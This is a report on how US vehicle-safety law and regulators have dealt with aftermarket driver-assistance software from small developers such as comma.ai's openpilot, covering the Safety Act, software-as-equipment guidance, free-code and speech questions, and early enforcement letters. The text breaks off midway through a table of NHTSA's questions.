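# How regulators have handled driver-assistance software released by individuals and small companies, and what it suggests for AI

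## What aftermarket driver assistance is and who regulates it

Aftermarket driver assistance is equipment that steers a car or controls its speed, supplied by someone other than the carmaker after the car is sold. It is usually a small computer with cameras that the owner sticks to the windshield and plugs into the car's wiring. Since 2015, individuals, volunteer groups and companies of at most a few dozen people ("small developers" from here on) have released software for these devices, much of it free to copy and change. Vehicle safety agencies have had to respond with laws written for carmakers. Governments have a decade of experience with this problem in cars, and they now face a similar one with capable AI models, which individuals and small groups can also publish and modify.

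The main case is comma.ai, founded in 2015 by George Hotz, who hacked the iPhone and the PlayStation 3 as a kid, according to Engadget's *opendbc* page. Hotz stepped back from daily operations in 2022, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The company cancelled its first product in 2016 after receiving a special order, a binding demand for answers, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal agency for vehicle safety. It then released its driving software, openpilot, as open source, and now sells a $999 windshield device, the comma four, to run it. By the company's count in late October 2026, more than 30,000 cars had a comma device, the product worked with over 350 models, and customers had driven about 414 million miles. In an earlier company count of just over 100 million miles, openpilot was engaged for 56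 percent of them, so the newer total probably includes a lot of ordinary driving by hand. NHTSA opened a defect investigation in September 2026 after five crashes that killed three people (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the scale that most of the industry uses to classify driving automation. NHTSA uses it too, and the table condenses the agency's one-page chart, *Levels of Automation*.

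| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, continuously | Drives and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Drives and supervises throughout |
| 3 | Drives, under limited conditions | Stays available and takes over on request |
| 4 | Drives, within a limited service area | Rides |
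| 5 | Drives on all roads in all conditions | Rides |

The most important distinction here is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the human is still the driver and "must constantly supervise", even with both feet off the pedals and no hand on the wheel, according to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout on the SAE scale. Carmakers have sold Level 2 systems since the mid-2010s. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that Level 3 began appearing in a few passenger cars in 2021, Level 4 taxis operate in cities such as Phoenix and Los Angeles, and nobody sells Level 5.

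A system's level indicates who is responsible for the driving, not how well the software drives. A system can run for hours on a highway without the driver touching anything and still be Level 2, because its maker requires the driver to supervise the whole time. openpilot is Level 2, since comma.ai advertises it as hands-free but with the driver's eyes on the road.

People supervise Level 2 systems badly. The Congressional Research Service lists failing vigilance, poor supervision and overreliance among the limitations that studies have found. It calls the overall safety evidence mixed: some analyses found lower crash rates than for ordinary driving, while the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. A common remedy is driver monitoring, a camera or sensor system that checks whether the driver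 is paying attention and warns them if not.

### How a windshield device controls a car

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, and in most models a controller area network (CAN) bus links them. Any computer on the bus can send a short message to all the others. Each message carries an identifier, which determines how the receivers decode it, and up to eight bytes of data in the classic version of the protocol.

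Factory driver assistance works through this network. When a lane-keeping system corrects the car's course, it sends a steering message over the bus, and the electric power steering unit turns the wheels. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance to the car ahead, controls the engine and brakes the same way. An aftermarket device sends the same kind of messages.

With openpilot, the owner first connects a car-specific harness of cables and connectors. The harness connects to two CAN buses and splits one of them, according to the documentation of *opendbc*, comma.ai's open-source library for communicating with cars. The device can then intercept the factory system's messages and replace them with its own.

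After that, a cycle repeats many times a second. A camera films the road through the windshield, and a neural network uses the images to predict the path the car should follow and the positions of vehicles ahead. From these predictions, the software works out how sharply to turn and how hard to accelerate or brake. A control program running a hundred times a second translates those targets into CAN messages in that car's format, and the power steering, engine and brake units carry them out. Meanwhile, a second camera monitors the driver, and safety firmware between the device and the car can block messages that break its rules.

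The last step is less simple than it sounds. On the Honda Civic, one of the first two cars that openpilot supported, the steering message has a field for torque, the twisting force on the steering, and none for the angle of the wheel. Early versions of openpilot therefore closed the loop with a standard piece of control engineering. The program subtracted the measured steering angle from the target angle to get an error *e*, then commanded

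torque = K₁ · *e* + K₂ · (the sum of *e* over time)

where K₁ and K₂ are constants that engineers tune for the car. The first term pushes harder the further the wheel is from its target. The second builds up when a small error persists, for example on a sloping road. With poor tuning the car wanders in its lane or overcorrects, which is one reason why software that drives well in one model may drive badly in another.

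comma.ai has moved more and more of this chain into neural networks. Since 2021 it has trained driving models without hand-coded features such as lane lines, and the release notes for *openpilot 0.11* describe training inside a learned simulator, a neural network that generates driving video for the driving model to practice on. That has a consequence for inspectors. Anyone can read openpilot's source code, but a reader is unlikely to find in it a rule for, say, a fire engine standing in the left lane.

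### Why a small developer can do this, and why cars differ

Carmakers already supply the expensive parts of a driver-assistance system. Haupt, a car owner, explains in *Endowing a Chevy Bolt with Self-Driving Capabilities Using an Openpilot-Derived System* that a factory lane-keeping system needs electric power steering and a network to carry its commands, so any car with that feature has the hardware to steer itself. According to the *opendbc* documentation, most cars since about 2016 have had electronically controllable steering, gas and brakes. An aftermarket developer has to add a camera, a computer, a cable and the software.

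Owners write most of the code that adapts openpilot to new cars. comma.ai pays bounties for this code and does the final safety and quality validation.

Developers do this adaptation separately for each model. *What is a car port?*, a page of comma.ai's documentation, explains that adding a new model from a familiar brand is easier than adding a new brand, because developers already know how the car's interfaces work. The company's list of 332 *Supported Cars* shows that openpilot's capabilities vary from car to car. It can steer a 2022 Honda Civic from a standstill, but it cannot steer a 2019 Chrysler Pacifica below 39 mph, and it leaves the Pacifica's speed to the factory cruise control. On a 2018 Honda Odyssey, openpilot controls speed but will not accelerate below 26 mph.

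So the Level 2 system a driver uses may be partly comma.ai's and partly the carmaker's, which complicates any crash inquiry. *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article in the Chinese car-industry outlet 汽车商业评论, points out that the steering, throttle and brake commands before a collision may not all come from the same system.

An aftermarket device can also switch off a car's own safety features. *Integration with Stock Features*, another page of the project's documentation, says openpilot aims to preserve factory functions such as automatic emergency braking, but the footnotes to *Supported Cars* list exceptions. On many cars, openpilot can take over speed control only in experimental versions of the software. Turning that option on disables the factory emergency braking on certain Hondas and on cars with Subaru's EyeSight system. Owners have to look for the option because comma.ai leaves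 it out of the standard release.

Most BMW, Mercedes and Land Rover models use a different network, FlexRay, which openpilot does not support. Openpilot also does not yet work with several Toyota models, including the 2025 Camry, because Toyota has added message authentication, which lets the car's computers check that a message comes from a legitimate sender. A carmaker's engineering decisions can therefore shut out small developers without a regulator's involvement.

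### Self-certification and type approval

The United States relies on self-certification, so the government does not approve new cars before they go on sale. According to NHTSA's website, manufacturers test their own vehicles and must certify that they comply with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover such things as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags. After cars go on sale, the agency can demand information, open an investigation (these generally take 4 to 18 months) and require a recall, in which the manufacturer has to notify owners and pay for the remedy. The Congressional Research Service observes that there is no standardized way to evaluate the safety of Level 2 systems. Checks on these systems before sale are therefore limited, and in practice regulation depends mostly on what NHTSA does afterwards.

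The European Union, Japan and many other places use type approval. The maker of a new model submits documents and samples to a public authority, and a laboratory that the authority recognizes tests the samples against detailed regulations. The maker can sell the model only after the authority issues a certificate for that type, and every later copy must match what the authority approved. Type approval covers whole cars and many individual systems and parts, including steering, so a device that takes over the steering of an approved car alters something the authority has examined. Depending on the country, the seller may need an approval for the device, or the owner may need to have the car inspected again.

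For a small developer, type approval and self-certification differ mainly in timing. Type approval requires a company to pay for testing before its first sale, when a company of ten people may have no revenue. Under self-certification, the company can sell first, and the regulator tends to ask questions once devices are on the road. The US agency can act earlier, though, as it did in 2016 when it questioned comma.ai before the company had sold any devices.

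### Federal and state powers

In the United States, federal regulators mostly oversee vehicles, while the states oversee how they are used. NHTSA sets standards for vehicles and motor vehicle equipment, which legally includes parts and accessories, even those sold separately. It also investigates defects in both. The states license drivers, register cars, write and enforce traffic law, run safety inspections, and set insurance and liability rules. They also decide who may test self-driving cars on their roads. The Congressional Research Service reports that 43 states had passed laws on automated vehicles by February 2026. These laws differ on permits, the kinds of deployment they allow, and whether a backup driver must sit in the car.

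Under federal law, where a federal safety standard is in effect, a state may regulate the same aspect of a vehicle's or part's performance only with an identical standard. Lane centering has no federal standard, so the law's wording seems to leave states some room to write their own rules for it, though a state that tried might face other legal objections.

### Five kinds of party

A carmaker's driver assistance comes from a company with a factory and a legal department. With an aftermarket device, a regulator may have to deal with up to five kinds of party, and one person or company can fill several of these roles.

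The seller of a finished device is the most familiar because, like the manufacturers that vehicle law already covers, it has an address, takes payment and may know who its customers are. The publisher of free code may have no address, take no payment and not know who its users are. comma.ai both sells a device and publishes free code, but it keeps the two separate. According to the *openpilot* project page, the owner of a comma four enters a web address during setup, and the device installs the software from there. The address can be comma.ai's own or somebody else's.

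Open-source driver-assistance software is often forked, meaning that someone other than the original developer publishes and maintains a modified version. FrogPilot, for example, is a fork of comma.ai's openpilot. openpilot's permissive MIT license lets anyone do this without asking, so comma.ai can't block a maintainer's changes. The maintainer may never have sold anything.

Owners usually install the device themselves, since comma.ai advertises a 15-minute job, but the installer could also be a garage, or a hobbyist who crimps a connector onto a bare harness because nobody sells one for that car. This matters legally because the US make-inoperative rule, which bans disabling required safety features, applies to certain businesses but not to owners working on their own cars. The owner also chooses the software and must supervise it while driving, a duty that falls mainly under state traffic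 law.

Haupt's Chevrolet Bolt shows how these roles can overlap. The owner was also the installer, the software was derived from openpilot, and the steering motor was General Motors'. If that car drifted out of its lane, the fault could lie with comma.ai's original code, a later developer's changes, the installation, the carmaker's hardware, or a driver who had stopped watching the road.

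## The statutes: what US vehicle safety law can require of a small developer

The main US law on vehicle safety is the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, or Safety Act, now chapter 301 of title 49 of the U.S. Code. Congress wrote it for companies that build cars and parts. It has few concessions for small companies and no separate rules for software. Whether it applies to someone who publishes driving software therefore depends mostly on what counts as a manufacturer and as motor vehicle equipment.

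### Manufacturers and equipment

Under section 30102 of the U.S. Code, a manufacturer is a person who manufactures or assembles motor vehicles or motor vehicle equipment, or who imports them for resale. A manufacturer doesn't have to be a certain size or make a profit, so one person assembling motor vehicle equipment in a garage can be a manufacturer.

Motor vehicle equipment means any of the following:

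- "any system, part, or component of a motor vehicle as originally manufactured";
- a similar part or component that someone makes or sells to replace or improve an original one, or "as an accessory or addition to a motor vehicle";
- any other device, article or apparel that someone makes, sells or delivers for use on public roads "with the apparent purpose of safeguarding users of motor vehicles", such as a motorcycle helmet.

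A windshield-mounted device that steers the car clearly fits the definition, because it is an addition to the car and does much the same job as the lane-keeping computer the carmaker installed.

The law then divides equipment by when it was installed. Original equipment was on the car when the first buyer took delivery, and the carmaker is responsible for it. All other equipment is "replacement equipment", even if it doesn't replace anything. So the maker of an aftermarket device, not the carmaker, has the legal duties for it.

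### Defects and recalls

No federal standard covers lane centering, so a developer has nothing to certify before selling a device that does it. The law applies to such a developer mainly through sections 30118 to 30120, which deal with defects and apply whether or not a standard exists.

A manufacturer that learns of a defect, and decides in good faith that it affects safety, must notify NHTSA and the owners. NHTSA's regulations give it five working days to report to the agency. If the manufacturer does nothing, NHTSA can make the decision itself. The agency publishes an initial finding, gives the manufacturer a chance to respond, and can then order a recall. The manufacturer can challenge the order in court.

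A manufacturer recalling replacement equipment must notify the most recent purchaser it knows of, and NHTSA can also require a public announcement. The manufacturer must then repair or replace the product free of charge, or refund the price. A software developer would normally choose to send an update, which costs little. If no update could fix the problem, refunding 10,000 devices at $999 each would cost about $10 million. Filing for Chapter 11 bankruptcy does not cancel the manufacturer's duties.

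All of this assumes a product with buyers. Someone who gives code away may have no list of purchasers and no price to refund.

### Questions, fines and injunctions

NHTSA's power to demand information is wider than its power to order recalls. Section 30166 of the U.S. Code allows it to send a general or special order to "any person", who must file reports or answer specific questions, under oath if the agency requires it. NHTSA can also hold hearings and subpoena witnesses and records. Its staff can inspect a factory or a crashed car, and can impound the car for up to 72 hours. If someone ignores an order, the government can ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt.

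Because the section covers any person, NHTSA can question a publisher of free code without first proving that the code is equipment. The publisher could still object that the agency may only ask questions "in carrying out this chapter", and that the chapter does not apply to free code. That objection would be harder to win than one against a recall, since an agency usually needs information before it can tell whether a law applies. NHTSA relied on this section for its 2016 special order to comma.ai.

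Manufacturers must also tell NHTSA, without being asked, about deaths and serious injuries that someone blames on a possible defect, once they receive actual notice. For most replacement equipment, NHTSA's regulations require reports only of incidents involving deaths. Congress barred these early-warning rules from requiring a manufacturer to keep or submit records of information it does not possess. A company that collects video from every drive may therefore have much more to report than one that collects nothing. NHTSA could narrow that gap by using its separate power to make manufacturers keep records, within reason.

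The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists the current fines in *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49*. In August 2026 the maximum was $27,874 per violation and $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. Each device counts as a separate violation in a recall failure, so a seller would reach the series maximum at about 5,000 devices. The fine for ignoring an order can accrue daily, up to roughly $10 million over a year.

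Few small developers could pay that, and NHTSA would probably not ask them to. When the agency sets or settles a fine, Section 30165 of the U.S. Code requires it to consider, as appropriate, factors including the severity of the risk, the number of defective items, whether the company knew its obligations, and the size of the business, "including the potential for undue adverse economic impacts". This is one of the few places where the Safety Act is more lenient toward small companies than large ones.

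The government needs a court order to force a company to stop selling a product. Under section 30163 of the U.S. Code, *Actions by the Attorney General*, the Justice Department can ask a federal judge to block a violation of the chapter. It can also ask the judge to block sales of a product with a safety defect, but that clause applies only after the manufacturer has given notice of the defect or NHTSA has ordered a recall. Where practicable, NHTSA must warn the company and hear its side before the government sues.

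### Disabling a car's safety features

Aftermarket driving software often has to override something the carmaker installed. Under the Safety Act, Section 30122 of the U.S. Code, *Making safety devices and elements inoperative*, prohibits any "manufacturer, distributor, dealer, rental company, or motor vehicle repair business" from knowingly disabling a device or design element installed to comply with a federal safety standard. This does not apply if the business reasonably believes nobody will use the vehicle while the device or element is disabled, except for testing during maintenance or repair.

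The list does not include owners, so someone who disables a required safety feature on their own car does not break this rule, though they may break a state's inspection or equipment law. The rule probably doesn't cover a friend who helps for free either, because the statute defines a repair business as a person "holding itself out to the public to repair for compensation".

The make-inoperative rule also covers only equipment that federal safety standards require. Carmakers voluntarily installed the emergency braking systems that openpilot's experimental speed control disables on some cars. In 2024 NHTSA adopted a standard requiring automatic emergency braking, but it originally gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply. On most cars now on the road, even a garage could therefore switch the feature off without breaking the rule. Interfering with the brakes themselves, or with electronic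 stability control, could break the rule because federal standards require both.

How the rule applies to a device seller is less clear. The seller is a manufacturer, so the rule binds it, but the customer usually installs the device. A court would have to decide whether a company "makes" a feature inoperative by selling a product that disables the feature once a customer plugs it in. NHTSA may not need an answer, since it could treat the loss of emergency braking as a defect in the device.

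### The 2016 guidance on software

The Safety Act's definitions don't mention software. In Enforcement Guidance Bulletin 2016-02, issued in September 2016 after 35 public comments on a draft, NHTSA (2016) said it considers software, including "programs, instructions, code, and data", to be motor vehicle equipment. This includes aftermarket software updates. Software running outside the car can also count in some circumstances if it connects to the car's systems.

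Some commenters questioned whether software and certain devices were equipment. NHTSA replied that the Safety Act expressed its authority over equipment "unequivocally", and that some non-traditional manufacturers might not realize they had responsibilities. The Center for Auto Safety (2016), a consumer group, had supported the agency's broad view of its enforcement authority in a comment.

Much of the bulletin explains how courts have understood defects. In the leading case, a 1975 decision about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation". The number must be more than trivial but can be a small share of the total. The court counted failures from foreseeable abuse by owners, and it accepted that a record of failures can be enough without an engineering explanation.

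If a neural network trained to drive keeps steering toward highway barriers, NHTSA can call it defective without finding out which of its parameters are responsible.

When NHTSA knows the cause of a software defect, it needs even less evidence, because in its view the defect exists "regardless of whether there have been any actual performance failures". Open-source projects discuss their bugs in public, so they may be giving the agency evidence of the cause, while a closed-source company's bug reports are private until somebody demands them.

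A defect also has to pose an unreasonable risk to safety before NHTSA can order a recall. The agency has to expect a non-negligible number of future crashes, injuries or deaths. For severe hazards, courts have accepted an "exceedingly small" number. Some defects, including those that cause a loss of control, automatically count as unreasonable risks.

For Level 2 systems, the most important passage in the bulletin concerns inattentive drivers. NHTSA said that a system that lets the driver give up control may pose an unreasonable risk if it "fails to adequately account for" foreseeable situations in which a distracted driver must take over. Telling drivers to watch the road may therefore not be enough. If it is foreseeable that many of them won't, the design has to account for that, for example through driver monitoring.

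The bulletin also covers abandoned software. If a manufacturer stops providing secure updates and a safety risk results, NHTSA may treat that as a defect requiring a recall. Providing updates is an ordinary business expense for a carmaker, but volunteers often stop maintaining a project when they change jobs or lose interest.

The bulletin was still on the website of NHTSA's parent department in June 2026 and appears to remain the agency's position. But it has never been binding. By its own terms, it is guidance without "the force or effect of law", and the agency can revise it without notice. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that judges must interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. If a developer went to court over whether software is equipment, NHTSA's view would count only as far as the judge found it persuasive.

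### What NHTSA cannot do

*NHTSA Releases Federal Automated Vehicle Policy*, an article in the trade publication AutoInc., lists four main tools that NHTSA had in 2016 for dealing with new vehicle technology. The agency could issue letters interpreting its rules, exempt vehicles from standards, write or amend standards, and act against defects. A regulator facing an untested steering device might want several other powers.

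US law doesn't require developers to get NHTSA's permission before they start selling a driving device, whereas a type-approval system would. Makers of equipment that no standard covers don't have to register with NHTSA either, so the agency may first learn of a product from the news.

No federal standard sets out how well a car with a Level 2 system, which controls steering and speed together, must hold its lane or how it must check on its driver. In *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), NHTSA reported that it began a rulemaking in March 2026 on performance requirements for automated driving systems, the higher-level systems (Levels 3 to 5) that do the driving themselves. Such rules usually progress slowly. The Congressional Research Service counted one final rule on automated vehicle technology since 2018 and ten others still in development as of March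 2026.

Brooks (2026), testifying to a House subcommittee for the Center for Auto Safety, called the omission a "Level 2 Loophole" and argued that federal automation programs should cover Level 2 systems. He argued that Level 2 has a lot in common with Level 3, since in both a human must be ready to take over within seconds. He mainly criticized Tesla, whose cars have many more users than any aftermarket device.

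Writing such a standard would be difficult. By law, a standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms, and manufacturers need to be able to run the tests themselves. A brake hose test can meet those conditions fairly easily, but it is harder to design an objective test for a device that works with hundreds of car models and whose driving model changes every few months.

NHTSA cannot order a company to stop selling a device immediately because it looks dangerous. It has to complete a defect decision, which usually takes months, or persuade the Justice Department to sue and a judge to agree. In the meantime, the agency can ask questions and publish warnings, but it has to rely on the company to stop voluntarily, which small companies sometimes do.

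NHTSA knew about these gaps in 2016. The same month as the bulletin, it published the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), which discussed new tools and authorities that might help. These included approval before deployment and cease-and-desist powers, as the law firm Dykema noted in *U.S. DOT/NHTSA Issues Federal Highly Automated Vehicle Policy* (2016), but a decade later the agency has neither.

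Congress may yet change the law. According to Consumer Reports (2026), the House Energy and Commerce Committee passed the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes a measure on misleading claims about automation, in May 2026. The committee intended the bill to become part of a larger transportation law. Congress was still negotiating that law in mid-September, Wilson (2026) reported in *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*.

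### The hardship exemption

Section 30113 of the Safety Act looks as if it might help small developers. It allows NHTSA to exempt a manufacturer temporarily from a safety standard if complying would cause "substantial economic hardship" and the company has tried in good faith to comply. Only companies that make no more than 10,000 vehicles a year can apply on this ground. The other grounds concern new safety features, low-emission vehicles, and vehicles that are at least as safe overall as ones that comply. Exemptions on those grounds cover at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

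The hardship exemption offers an aftermarket developer almost nothing. It exempts only motor vehicles, and a windshield device is not one. It also waives only safety standards, and no standard covers lane centering. The duties that could ruin a small developer concern defects, and the exemption leaves those in place.

A neighboring section, 30114, does cover equipment. Since April 2025, NHTSA has accepted applications under it for American-made vehicles and equipment used for purposes such as research, demonstrations and racing. But this section too provides exemptions from standards, so it would help a developer only if its product conflicted with one.

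### One program, six ways to release it

Suppose a developer writes a program that steers a car and controls its speed, and the program sometimes fails to brake for stopped trucks. The developer's legal position depends heavily on how the program gets into the car.

| How the program reaches the car | What applies | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A company sells it in a finished device | The seller is a manufacturer of replacement equipment, with recall and reporting duties (30118–30120, 30166) and fines for breaking them (30165) | High |
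| (b) The developer publishes it free as code | NHTSA can question the publisher (30166). Recall duties apply only if free code is equipment (30102) | Fairly high for questions, low for recalls |
| (c) The buyer installs it on hardware sold without it | The hardware seller has the duties in (a) for the device. Its responsibility for the software is open to argument | High for the hardware. For the software, moderate if the seller also publishes it, low if a stranger does |
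| (d) Someone else publishes it as a fork | If free code is equipment, the fork's maintainer is its manufacturer. NHTSA can question both the maintainer and the original developer (30166) | Low for recalls |
| (e) A repair shop fits it | The shop may not knowingly disable a feature that a federal standard requires (30122) | High that the rule binds the shop, low that a typical installation breaks it |
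| (f) The owner fits it | The make-inoperative rule does not apply. State traffic and inspection laws do | High |

The finished device in (a) is the easy case, but even here the answer rests on the statute's wording and NHTSA's interpretation of it. No court appears to have ruled on an aftermarket driving device.

Row (c) describes roughly how comma.ai sells the comma four. A hardware seller could argue that it sells a small computer with cameras and that the customer decides what to run on it. A judge would be hard to persuade if the company also sold a harness for each model of car, published the most popular driving software and advertised the two together. Defects include defects in performance, and the performance of a device that drives only after downloading software can hardly be judged without that software. If the argument succeeded, any company could avoid a recall by shipping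 its product without software. The argument is stronger when the buyer installs a third party's program that the seller has never seen.

Forks add a practical problem because NHTSA has to find a maintainer before it can send them an order, and the maintainer may use a pseudonym or live abroad. Foreign manufacturers that offer equipment for import into the United States must name an agent there to receive legal papers, but it is doubtful whether posting code on a website that Americans can visit counts as offering it for import. NHTSA may find it easier to pursue the company whose hardware the fork runs on, which raises the question of whether a company has to recall devices because of someone else's software.

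Because the rule includes the word "knowingly," a mechanic at the repair shop in (e) has probably not broken it by plugging in a harness without knowing that the software will interfere with a required feature.

In (f), an owner who installs the program could in theory be "assembling" motor vehicle equipment, which would make them a manufacturer, but a recall would make little sense when the only person to notify is the one who did the work. NHTSA has long said that the make-inoperative rule does not stop owners from modifying their own cars. It can still send the owner questions, and the owner is still responsible for driving the car.

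### Is free code equipment?

The best argument that free driving software is equipment is that the statute covers parts "manufactured or sold", so a part can qualify even if nobody ever sells it. In letters interpreting the law, NHTSA has used a similar test for accessories. A substantial part of the product's expected use must relate to operating or maintaining vehicles, and ordinary vehicle users must buy "or otherwise acquire" it. Free driving software meets both conditions. It also creates the same danger as software that costs money.

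The opposing argument is that the statute describes physical things. "Part", "component", "device" and "article" are odd words for a text file, and "manufacturing" and "assembling" are odd words for writing one. Source code in a public repository cannot steer anything until someone builds it, loads it onto a computer and connects the computer to a car. Many people who download the code never do this, and may instead want to study it or use a piece of it in a robot.

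The recall provisions also fit free software badly. They require notices to purchasers and a free repair, replacement or refund. Fines apply per defective item, and it is unclear how many items there are when one person posts a file and 5,000 people copy it. A publisher could argue that Congress would have written these sections differently if it had meant to cover information given away for free.

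The case for treating code as equipment gets stronger as the code approaches a working product. A ready-to-install release with instructions for a specific car model looks much more like an accessory than a research repository does. A court could well draw the line somewhere between the two without deciding whether code in general is equipment.

### Is publishing it protected speech?

Even if free code counts as equipment, the First Amendment may limit what the government can do about it. The leading cases come from the 1990s, when US export rules treated strong encryption software somewhat like a weapon and required a license to publish it online.

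Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with him that his source code was protected expression. It therefore held that the export licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that it made people get official permission before they could speak. The panel's opinion is not precedent, because the full court withdrew it when it decided to rehear the case. The government relaxed the export rules before the judges could rule again.

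Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that the government may consider what the code can do, and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules restricting his posting were valid. The decision is still good law in that circuit.

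Developers of driving software can make the same argument. Their code is public so that other people can read, criticize and improve it, as openpilot's users do. A rule that required them to get a license before publishing would look a lot like the one Bernstein challenged.

Later decisions are less helpful to them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A year earlier, in *CFTC v. Vartuli*, the same court had considered software that gave customers instructions for buying and selling currency futures. The sellers had marketed it as something to obey without thinking, and the court found that this use of language was not protected. Software that sends torque commands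 to a steering motor gives people even less opportunity to consider its message.

These cases suggest that First Amendment limits depend on what NHTSA tries to do. The First Amendment is unlikely to prevent the recall of a device that a company sells, because a recall restricts a product. NHTSA can probably also require a publisher to answer factual questions about crashes. An order for a volunteer to take down source code would be much more vulnerable to challenge, and a requirement to get approval before publication would be the most vulnerable. Advance approval is also the power that NHTSA most obviously lacks, and Congress would have the most trouble extending it to free code.

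No US court appears to have decided either question for vehicle software. If one does, it may have to treat the source code and the trained driving model separately. Programmers can read source code and learn from it, which was the basis of Junger's victory. A driving model is a file of millions of numbers that nobody can read in that way, although researchers share such files and experiment on them. openpilot relies on its model for many of the decisions about where the car goes.

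## The enforcement record: letters and orders to small developers, 2015 to 2018

US regulators can legally ask a small developer almost anything, but they cannot quickly stop it from selling. Few of their letters to small developers are public, so it is harder to tell how they use these powers in practice. The known cases from 2015 to 2018 involve the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and NHTSA, and none seems to have reached a court.

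### California and the home-built Acura

In 2015 George Hotz, comma.ai's founder, modified an Acura to steer itself. According to a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2016), he used cheap off-the-shelf cameras and GPS units, and software that learned as the car drove. A Businessweek reporter who rode along that December found a joystick in place of the gear knob.

The DMV then sent Hotz a cease-and-desist letter, a demand to stop something the sender considers unlawful. *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016), a Reuters report published by Fortune, dates the letter to January 2016. Such a letter is not binding by itself, so if the recipient ignores it, the sender has to go to court or use some other power.

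California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads. To get one, a developer needed a $5 million insurance policy and a driver training program. Fortune (2016) reported that the state's definition covered any car capable of driving itself with nobody actively controlling or monitoring it. Hotz replied that his system fell outside the definition because a driver had to watch it constantly and step in when necessary.

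That was a decent argument for a Level 2 system, although Hotz weakened it by also calling his product a self-driving kit. The definition depends on what a car is capable of, so the software's failures supported his case for not needing a permit. When two Reuters reporters rode with him in September 2016, the device lost its connection to the sensors that locate other cars, and Hotz had to leave the highway and restart everything. The car also struggled to steer itself onto freeway on-ramps (Reuters, *US tech startup Comma.ai giving away self-driving car software*, The Express Tribune, 2016).

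Hotz kept working on the software. He later complained of unannounced visits from California officials who wanted to see what he was building, but the 2016 press accounts mention no fine or lawsuit.

Uber tried the same argument in San Francisco in December 2016, with less success. It said its cars needed no permit because a driver and an engineer sat in the front seats, ready to take over. The DMV's chief counsel threatened legal action, and the department then revoked the cars' registrations, which ended the tests, according to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith had listed revoking the registrations among the state's options, along with a court injunction and traffic tickets for the drivers, according to an article on the website of Stanford CIS, a law and technology center.

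Revoking registrations works well against a company that tests a known fleet in one city, but it would be much less practical against software that strangers install in their own cars.

### Cruise's highway kit

Cruise Automation, a San Francisco startup, tried to sell a self-steering kit before Hotz did. In June 2014 it announced the RP-1, a $10,000 highway autopilot for Audi A4s and S4s from 2012 onward (Autoblog, 2014). Using a sensor pod on the roof and a computer in the trunk, it would keep the car in its lane and a safe distance behind the car in front. Cruise offered 50 units and planned to start installing them in early 2015, according to BGR.

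Cruise did get a California test permit. *Cruise Aftermarket Autonomy Puts Test Cars on the Road* (McGlaun, 2015) linked the permit to the RP-1, and that December *DMV won't unleash robocars on CA roads* (CalWatchdog, 2015) listed Cruise among the permit holders, along with Google, Tesla and BMW. So a small company could get through California's permit process. Cruise may have needed the permit more than Hotz did, though, because during 2015 it switched to software for fully autonomous cars.

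That switch is why the kit never reached the market. Griffith (2016) reported in *Driven in the Valley*, a Fortune profile of the founders, that they had run into "a major roadblock" because they would have to customize the kit for hundreds of makes and models. In 2016 General Motors agreed to pay $1 billion, including performance incentives, for the 40-person company, which had not yet launched a product.

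The evidence suggests that Cruise's kit disappeared because of engineering costs, not regulation. It disappeared at about the same time as Hotz's first product, but Griffith's account doesn't mention a regulator as a cause. openpilot later got around the same engineering costs by having its users do much of the work of adapting the software to new cars.

### NHTSA's order to comma.ai

In September 2016, at a technology conference in San Francisco, Hotz announced the comma one, a $999 device that he planned to sell by the end of the year. It would replace the rearview mirror and work with certain Hondas and Acuras.

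On October 20, comma.ai published a blog post on the device's safety and legality, reprinted in full in *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit* (Crowe, 2016). The company said that the device did the same things as Honda's own driver assistance, only better, and "should be legal everywhere the Honda systems are". It also guaranteed that pressing either pedal or the cancel button would return full control to the driver at once, and that the software would keep its steering and braking commands within the limits of Honda's own system.

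NHTSA replied a week later, on October 27, with a letter and a special order. In the letter, the agency wrote that it was "insufficient to assert" that the driver remained responsible, because some drivers would probably use the product in ways that exceeded its purpose. It "strongly encourage[d]" Hotz to delay selling or deploying the device "unless and until you can ensure it is safe", and warned that it could prohibit sales if it found the device defective.

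The request to delay was not a ban, and Hotz could legally have started selling the next day. Only the special order was binding, and it required him to answer 15 questions under oath by November 10. Tatarevic, in *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel*, went through them one by one. They fall into these groups:

| Subject | Questions | What NHTSA wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
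| Installation and use | 1–3 | How the device is installed, what it does beyond the car's existing features, and how a driver uses it, with copies of the instructions |
| Safe operating conditions | 4 | The roads, areas, speeds, traffic, weather and times of day in which it is safe, and what the driver must do |
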